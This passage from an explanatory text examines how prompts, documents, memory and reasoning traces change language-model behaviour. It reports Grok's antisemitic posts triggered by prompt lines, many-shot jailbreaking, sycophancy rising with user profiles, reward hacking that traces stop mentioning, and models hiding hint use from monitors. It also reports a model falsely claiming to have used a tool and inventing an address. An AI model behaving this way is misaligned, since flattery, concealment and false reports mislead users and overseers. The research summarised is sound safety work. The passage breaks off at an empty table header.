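Anthropic could remove most of a long prompt without measurable harm, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed three lines for a serious failure. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social network X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the account that replies to users. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

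xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing or changing parts of the instructions to see what difference each makes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

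None of these lines is an instruction to produce antisemitic content, but according to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values in some cases, and to reinforce any views a user had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. The effect therefore depended on the earlier posts in the thread. Under a post about gardening, the same lines might only have made Grok's reply chatty.

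xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. This fits a fault that left the weights unchanged, but the weights still mattered. Another model might have refused to match the tone of a hateful thread, and Grok could write such posts only because its weights already gave them some probability. An instruction can bring out a tendency in the weights, as these lines apparently did, or suppress one, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins was meant to.

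An earlier prompt change complicates xAI's diagnosis. PolitiFact reported that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users saw Grok's answers shift to the right, and that the programmer Lucas Hansen attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Both suspected causes are instructions, so the case is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's behavior without retraining, but weaker evidence about which lines were responsible.

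### Facts and skills

A prompt leaves the model's weights and design unchanged, so they still determine what the model does with its input. A prompt can supply a fact because assistants can already read a sentence and use it in an answer. "The limit is 60 days" is enough to answer the headphones question. But a prompt cannot, by itself, give a model a skill that its weights do not support. A skill is a way of turning many inputs into correct outputs, and describing one helps only if the model can carry it out.

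This argument is empty if "support" just means that some prompt works. Testing it requires a model whose training is fully known. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, using a coin with a random bias for each sequence. They then looked for six-token prefixes that would adapt the networks to new tasks.

For a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, theory predicts that a long enough text prompt will work, because it can make the network predict as if the flips came from that coin. In the experiment, the best six-flip prompt fell slightly short, but a soft prompt succeeded. A soft prompt is a sequence of numerical vectors that need not correspond to any tokens, so a user cannot type one.

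The other task used a coin whose chance of landing heads was either 20% or 80%, with both equally likely. No prefix produced the best possible predictions, and neither did soft prompts of 25 vectors. A run of mostly tails suggests a coin biased towards tails, and an even mixture suggests a fair coin, but the network cannot infer from any sequence of flips that the chance of heads is either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. Changing all the weights did produce the best possible predictions. A large language model might understand the rule if a user stated it in words, and Genewein and colleagues accept that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for such a model.

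*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar limit in safety tests. Response bias is a model's general tendency towards one response, such as refusal, and discriminability is how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. A system prompt that says "Be cautious" may make a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The proof constructs a transformer whose weights already contain one very general skill, the ability to run programs, and the prompt acts as the program. The theorem does not show that training gives ordinary language models the same ability.

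A prompt can get a model to follow a procedure that was not in its training data if the model can already carry out the steps and combine them reliably.

Other theorems limit what prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that no single prompt, even a soft one, can make a one-layer transformer fit at the same time. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study ordinary text prompts for transformers of any depth. They prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length may grow polynomially with the length of the answers.

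Part of their reasoning relies on counting. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are Tᴸ possible answers of length L but far fewer prompts that are much shorter than L, so most arbitrary long answers have no short prompt that reliably produces them. Short prompts often work because useful answers are far more predictable than arbitrary strings. Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt's direct influence fades over a long answer. "Reply in Spanish" can still set the language of a whole essay, because the Spanish words already written make more Spanish likely.

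A prompt can also be too long. Yu and colleagues prove that every transformer has a prompt length beyond which it gives nearly the same answer to all questions of equal length that end in the same token. This happens because the question becomes a tiny part of the input, which dilutes the attention it receives. They do not prove that this length is short, and current assistants answer questions after prompts of many thousands of tokens.

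Finding the best prompt is hard even when a good one exists. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Developers can still find good prompts by trial and error, but a prompt tuned on a few examples may fail on others. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the paper's general bound requires about 940,000 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new cases is within 10 percentage points of the measured rate. This bound covers the worst case, and testing a prompt takes far fewer examples if its writer had not seen them beforehand.

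## How documents, examples and conversation history change the answer

Besides instructions, the context can include documents, worked examples, earlier messages and notes saved from past conversations. The model uses these as evidence, and they can change its answer a great deal without changing its weights.

### Examples as evidence

A model that receives a few examples of a task often carries on in the same way. This is called in-context learning. Researchers often describe it as belief updating, where "belief" means the probability that the model in effect gives to one behaviour rather than another. By Bayes' rule,

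log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [p(examples | behaviour) / p(examples | no behaviour)]

The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are the odds before the examples, and the posterior odds are the odds after them. The evidence term is large if the examples are much more likely with the behaviour than without it.

Suppose the shop's assistant has a 1% chance of answering in rhyme, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example reply in rhyme added to the context multiplies those odds by 2.5. Five examples multiply them by 2.5⁵, or about 97.7, so the odds become 97.7 to 99 and the probability rises to about 50%.

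| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 2.5% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 50% | 71% | 94% | 99% |

Every example adds the same amount to the log odds of a behaviour, but the first raises its probability by only 1.5 percentage points and the fifth raises it by 21. A behaviour can therefore seem absent for several examples and then appear suddenly.

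Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more realistic formula on Llama-3.1-8B. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a certain character would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in character. Their formula is

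log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The last term covers activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. In that term, m is the strength of the steering and a is the model's sensitivity to it. With no steering and α at zero, the equation reduces to the simple formula above.

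The main difference from the simple version is that α is greater than zero, so the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If α were 0.5, 25 examples would give only five times as much evidence as one, and the assistant would need about 25 rhyming replies instead of five to reach 50%.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for in-character answers to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Within a moderate range, steering acted like a change in the prior odds, moving the curve left or right. A test with deliberately swapped sentiment labels gave similar results, so the pattern is not limited to characters.

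The formula describes averages over many questions better than single answers, and the tests covered only models with fewer than 10 billion weights. A good fit also doesn't prove that the network carries out Bayes' rule internally. But the formula helps explain why post-training can make a behaviour rare without making it impossible to elicit. When the prior odds of a behaviour are low, the prompt needs more examples to produce it. An attack called many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a long prompt with examples of misbehaviour.

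### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

The same arithmetic applies to the returns page. In the earlier invented figures, the model without the page gave "30" days a probability of 70% and "60" a probability of 5%, so the odds favoured 30 by 14 to 1. To make 60 19 times as likely as 30, the page has to multiply the odds in favour of 60 by 266. If the odds had started at 10,000 to 1 in favour of 30, the same evidence would leave 60 with a probability below 3%. So a model should follow a page less readily when the page contradicts something the model learned very firmly.

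Early experiments seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts their training. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, but Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the documents used. Longpre's team swapped a name in an existing passage whose other details still fitted the original name, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

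Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a sentence that gave a false answer. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user introduced the sentence with "New source disagrees." In a smaller test of 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

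| Model | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

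Most models followed the false sentence almost every time when nothing else in the context opposed it. When the context also contained the model's own answer, each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's Wikipedia page views cut the odds of following the sentence by 31–40%, although the evidence for Gemini was weak. That answer had less effect when the user quoted it than when it appeared as the model's own earlier message. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user wrote "You said" followed by its answer, compared with 84.0% when the answer was in its own turn.

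The instruction about which source to use had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, the models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three proprietary models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) mostly ignored the document, while Llama and DeepSeek often still followed it.

Some of the figures need careful interpretation. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so for many of the obscure facts they had little accurate knowledge that a document could override. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of the conversations that included its own earlier answer, which makes it appear to have stuck to its memory more often than it did. Llama resisted some sentences because they were absurd, such as one that named a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*.

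An experiment in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested how well models could follow an instruction to answer from memory when the prompt also contained a relevant passage. It used questions that each model had answered consistently across several phrasings. The passage either agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed, but it fell to 33.7% with the plausible contradiction and 71.8% with the absurd one.

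GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake, relying on its stored knowledge when it had to answer from the passage alone. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage absurdly contradicted that knowledge than when the passage matched it. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out a sentence. The two experiments used different models, documents and instructions, so they can't show why GPT-5.5 resisted false text so much better. A plausible passage is probably harder to disregard than a single sentence.

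Repeating a passage also made models rely on it more. Sun and colleagues found that repetition improved answers on tasks that depended on the passage about as much as a careful explanation of the contradiction did. The explanation did more harm than repetition when the model was supposed to answer from memory.

Fouilhé and colleagues, who found mixed effects of country frequency in their test of false capitals, extended the test to subjects such as athletes' sports and book authors. Larger models tended to keep their stored answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 across the 31 models). Replacing the one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points.

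Other changes did not consistently raise or lower reliance on the context. Post-training made the Qwen3 models follow the context more on average, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models keep their stored answers more. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the statement from 29% to 93%, while similar filler lowered the rate by as much as 39 percentage points in some Ministral-3 models. Changing only the phrasing of the question, such as by starting it with "Of course", could shift reliance on stored knowledge by up to 95 points. A single test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally relies more on the context or on its stored knowledge.

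### Why neither source should always win

For the headphones question, the assistant should follow the shop's page. The 30-day policies in its training data show what shops usually do, which is weak evidence about this shop. But if a customer asks whether 60 days is unusually generous, the assistant needs its stored knowledge of other shops' policies, which the page doesn't provide. If a search returns a forum post claiming that the shop accepts returns for ten years, the assistant should doubt the post.

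Suppose a shop's web page is right 98% of the time when it contradicts what a model learned in training about the shop's rules. Suppose also that a random web page is right only 2% of the time when it contradicts what the model learned about a capital city. A model that always follows the page will do well on the shop's rules and badly on capital cities. A model that always answers from its training will be right in at most 2% of the conflicts about the rules and 98% of those about capitals. To do well on both, the model has to take account of the source and the question.

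When a model grades answers, its stored knowledge can interfere. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home. According to the supplied passage, they can, with sandpaper and motor oil. The model being graded repeated the passage, as its task required, and its answer matched the answer key, "Yes". The grader, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That was a grading error, but a person with a toothache would want an assistant to reject the passage for the same reason.

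Developers can reduce the ambiguity by stating which source to use for which question, as the shop does in its system prompt by telling the assistant to follow the shop's own policy. Retrieved text that lacks the answer can still cause other errors.

### How accuracy changes as inputs grow

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A model that accepts a million tokens may still perform worse on longer inputs, a decline engineers call context rot.

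The newest models show almost none of this decline on some retrieval tests. In OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, a model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long context. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million.

Tasks that require combining many parts of the input are harder. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between nodes and, in one version, asks which nodes can be reached in a given number of steps. Agentpedia, quoting Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier version that asks only which nodes link directly to a given node, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 with a million tokens.

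*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents, which have to find the relevant text themselves. It has 15 kinds of task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions fixed but added courses, messages or products, so that everything the agent might need to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each size had 75 test cases, and a program checked whether the final files and records were correct.

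| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some agents stopped too early. One checked only the first 100 of a shop's more than 200 products and finished after finding none that met the criteria. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also forgot instructions about file formats or overlooked exam dates that appeared only in emails.

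The scores do not isolate the effect of length, because a larger set of courses can mean more exams to enter as well as more text to read. If an agent gets each entry right 99% of the time, it completes a 10-entry table without error 90% of the time, but a 100-entry table only 37% of the time. The software also cut off the oldest text in runs that exceeded a model's limit, which was 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 130,000 for DeepSeek V3.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so the scores are better evidence of how tasks get harder than of what the best agents can do now.

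### Length, competing facts and the number of steps

The length of extra text may matter less than its content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared inputs of equal length in five small open models. Adding one statement that gave a conflicting value for the item in question increased the retrieval loss by a factor of 9 to 110. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention that went to the correct statement explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2–8%. This suggests that an old returns page with a 30-day limit could mislead the shop's assistant more than many pages about kettles. Larger models may handle such conflicts better.

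Agents also succeed less often when a task has more steps that depend on earlier ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their normal history with agents that had a compressed history or one padded with extra text. Each doubling in the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the normal history, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with compression. At these rates, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-step tasks would succeed on about 61% of 32-step tasks with its normal history and 36% with a compressed one. Padding lowered success overall but did not significantly change how steeply it declined as steps were added.

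Compression likely hurts in part because it loses detail. OpenAI acknowledges that repeated summaries in Codex could omit why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes as it works and search its earlier context, so it can still recover a detail missing from the notes. Anthropic reports that saved notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, which suggests that the benefit depends on how well a model uses its notes.

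In *LOCA-bench*, replacing the conversation history with a summary at 128,000 tokens slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score, from 21.3% to 24.0%, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's, from 38.7% to 36.0%. Letting the model write code that called the tools and returned only the result worked better. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 49.3%, partly because long tool outputs no longer filled the context.

A more elaborate framework did not help Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded on 34.0% of these tasks when Zeng and colleagues ran it directly, but on only 26.7% inside Claude Agent, Anthropic's own agent framework. In some runs, Claude started several subagents (separate model runs that handle parts of a task) without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing useful, so Claude had to do the work itself in a context that was already filling up, and it sometimes invented the missing details.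 The difference is only five or six tasks out of 75 and could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test a framework with a particular model before assuming that it helps.

### Long conversations and saved memories

A conversation also contains evidence about the user. If a customer writes in French, the model is more likely to reply in French, and a saved note that the customer is new to audio equipment may lead to a simpler explanation. Such evidence can also make a model flatter the user or agree when it shouldn't.

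*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

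Without any conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. Adding a student's full history raised the rate by 12 percentage points, while a short memory profile drawn from that history raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the full history added 2 points and the profile added 33. For Llama 4 Scout, conversation history added 25 points and even unrelated conversations added 15, but profiles made no significant difference. Neither history nor profiles significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate.

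The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused some of the increase. The study also counted any reply without criticism as a failure, which assumes that the Reddit users had judged each case correctly.

Because agreement is often the right response, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted it as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users and tested 14 models, with and without information about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

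A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect. A long context did not cause it either, since 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. When those questions came between the user's own profile and the user's message, the rate was only 2.4 points above the baseline. Personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were somebody else's. A personal conversation may make an agreeable reply more likely whoever the user is, while a matching profile gives the model more specific views to agree with.

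These increases are much smaller than the largest that Jain and colleagues found, but the studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy. The fictional profiles were also clear and complete, while a real assistant's saved notes may be sparse or wrong. So neither study can show how often memory leads to bad advice in everyday use.

Repeated disagreement can shift a model's position within a single conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, over ten turns of pushback, models became increasingly likely to adopt the user's side of a debate. Rebuttals that drew heavily on the user's language and experience changed the model's position more often than generic ones, but lightly personalised rebuttals did not. In a second test, models increasingly gave in to the user's immediate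 wants at the expense of the user's long-term goal. Personal details also made the language of single replies more sycophantic.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, most models were less likely to accept a contradicting source if they had already given an answer in the conversation. If the shop's assistant has wrongly told a customer that the limit is 30 days, it may therefore be slower to accept the page with the correct limit. If it has correctly said 60 and the customer keeps insisting on 90, the repeated objections may eventually lead it to change its answer.

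Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers summarise user profiles differently, or leave them out, for tasks that call for factual correction. The shop's assistant might need a customer's language and order history, for example, but not a note that the customer dislikes being contradicted. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages from the context, but the harness may still add the saved profile.

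## What intermediate reasoning does to the answer

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is part of the context for its final answer. Unlike a returns page or a saved note, the trace comes from the model itself, so it can differ each time the model receives the same request. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all the traces the model might write:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(trace | context) × p(answer | context, trace)

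Suppose the returns page is in the context when the customer asks about the headphones. In this invented example, the assistant compares 40 days with the page's 60-day limit in 90% of its traces, and then says yes 99% of the time. In the other 10%, it uses the common 30-day limit, and then says yes only 2% of the time. The overall chance of a yes is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.02, or about 89%. If an instruction to check the page first raised the share of traces that use the 60-day limit to 98%, the chance of a yes would rise to about 97%, even if each kind of trace led to a yes as often as before.

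A model can produce far too many reasoning traces to add up their probabilities one by one, but running it many times gives an estimate of how likely each answer is. A system can also return the most common answer from several runs. When there are two possible answers, a majority vote of 11 independent runs is right 75% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only 25% of the time if each run has a 40% chance.

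### Why writing out steps helps

A trace gives the model more computation for each problem, since a 1,000-token trace means 1,000 passes through the network before the answer. These passes can also build on one another. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token, and further steps can then start from it. For example, to find who is eight levels above Ana in her company, the model can write down one manager at a time, so that each step follows only one link.

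The trace also stores partial results. To multiply 47 by 86, a model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then use attention to retrieve both products and add them to get 4,042. If the model mistakenly writes 3,670 for the first product, it will probably reach 3,952 unless it checks that step. If the harness drops the trace, the model loses the partial results too, as happened when Claude Code lost its reasoning history.

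### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is how much a model reasons before it answers, usually measured in tokens. For the gpt-oss models, a line in the system message sets the effort to low, medium or high, and the models learned in training to write longer reasoning traces at higher settings. Developers can switch the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on or off. A harness can also cap the length of the trace and make the model answer when it reaches the limit. Companies sometimes change the default effort, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's.

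Extra reasoning usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, can reach at most 90% by reasoning, and closes half of the remaining gap with every 1,000 tokens. The first 1,000 tokens add 15 percentage points, while the fourth 1,000 add fewer than two for about the same compute. The accuracy ceiling depends on other layers. Without the order-lookup tool, for example, the shop's assistant can't work out when the customer bought the headphones, however long it reasons.

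More reasoning can lower accuracy. Gema and colleagues showed in 2025 that models did worse on some tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details, as their reasoning traces grew longer. But more reasoning can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort, although it used more computation.

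### Whether the trace determines the answer

In the formula, the trace matters if p(answer | context, trace) differs from one trace to another. If it were the same for every trace, the context alone would determine the probability of each answer. Traces can matter a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with AIME problems, replacing a few tokens in a base model's solutions nearly doubled its success rate.

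Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning trace by cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once. If the shop's assistant answers yes after the first sentence as well as after the full trace, the rest of the trace probably didn't affect that answer. Researchers can also edit the trace, for example by changing 60 to 30, and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used both tests in 2023 and found that answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. The result of an edit can be hard to interpret, though, because a model that corrects a planted error gives the same answer as one that doesn't use its trace.

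Resampling avoids planting text that the model would never have written. Researchers stop the trace just before a sentence, let the model write many alternatives and continue from each, and compare the final answers:

effect of a sentence = p(answer | text so far, sentence) − p(answer | text so far, another sentence)

Suppose the model answers yes in 98% of continuations after it writes "The page gives a limit of 60 days", but in 70% when it writes something else at that point. The sentence then raises the chance of a yes by 28 percentage points. A small difference may only mean that the model would have stated the same fact a little later. Bogdan and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that the most influential sentences tended to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

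A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. To test faithfulness, they add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and check whether the model switches to B and whether its trace mentions the note. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

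Chance complicates such counts. If a model answers B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and 50 of 100 with one, about 30 of those 50 answers would probably have been B anyway, so the hint might appear as a reason in only 20 traces even if all 50 were faithful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that makes these estimates more reliable when random variation dominates.

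The difficulty of the hint also affects whether the written reasoning reveals its use, because a model can use "the answer is B" without writing any steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without written working, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it.

### What a trace reveals to a monitor

An incomplete trace can still help someone check the model. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint or cheated on a task. The monitor is often another model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) considers human readers instead and measures legibility (whether a person can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output).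 It treats faithfulness separately, since a clear and complete argument may not be the one the model used.

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitorability by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it never clears honest work.

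OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the models' reasoning traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Results were much worse on Scruples, a test of whether traces reveal sycophancy. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, gave monitors more useful information. The reasoning traces from these follow-ups helped monitors more than the answers did, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their answers to the user.

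Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs but changed little overall. OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might reduce it.

### Why traces may become less informative

Rewarding a model for what its trace contains can teach it to leave things out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyzes a small training run where the reward took the trace into account. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring) rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward ignored the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

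Companies have sometimes applied this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes training runs at OpenAI in which the models that scored responses could read the traces. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI presented evidence that its error had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that even rewards for the final answer may affect the trace, because many of the same weights produce both.

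A different reward can make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding the mutual information between the trace and the output, which is

average of log [p(output | context, trace) / p(output | context)]

The denominator is the sum over traces given above. The reward is high when knowing the trace makes the output much easier to predict. Computing the reward requires no monitor, so it does not train the model to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose traces had become less informative, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

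Models may also become harder to monitor because they can solve more problems without a reasoning trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied this ability and how well models can control what a trace contains. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a trace, and some design changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI concludes that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, but calls both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write out its reasoning.

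Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A loss of 0.80 gives a perplexity of 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. This improvement may help explain why unwritten reasoning has recently become a more pressing concern, although a change of tokenizer makes the older figures harder to compare.

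A model's architecture may add to the effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal activity through the same layers more than once before writing a token. This would let the model build on a result from its later layers without putting it into words. According to Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, its reasoning traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

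The evidence on control is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their traces, and that this control decreased with more post-training or longer reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect probably depends on the model and how developers train it. Control also varies between companies' models, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control before the benchmark for measuring it existed.

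### When better reasoning leads to invented tools

Training a model to reason better can make some errors more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied tool hallucination, in which a model responds as if it were using a tool it does not have, or misuses an irrelevant one. They built a benchmark around 296 tools. In one task, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but it has no tools. In the other, the request needs a missing tool and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tasks is to tell the user that the model can't do what they asked.

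Reviewers removed questions that a model could partly answer from stored knowledge, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses. In one example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant's address with a named tool, but the model had no tools available. It claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained this model with reinforcement learning on synthetic problems that required it to reason and combine tools. Its reward on new problems of the same kind rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no tools and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant tool. Every training problem was solvable with the tools supplied, so training never rewarded the model for recognising that a tool was missing.

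Practice with tools may have taught the model to call them too readily, but that can't be the whole explanation for the rise in hallucination. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same starting model only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools, and both hallucination rates still rose as its mathematics improved.

In the third experiment, Yin and colleagues tested other ways of adding reasoning. They compared ordinary models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode off and on. They later added four pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The table gives hallucination rates without and with the added reasoning.

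| Models compared | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
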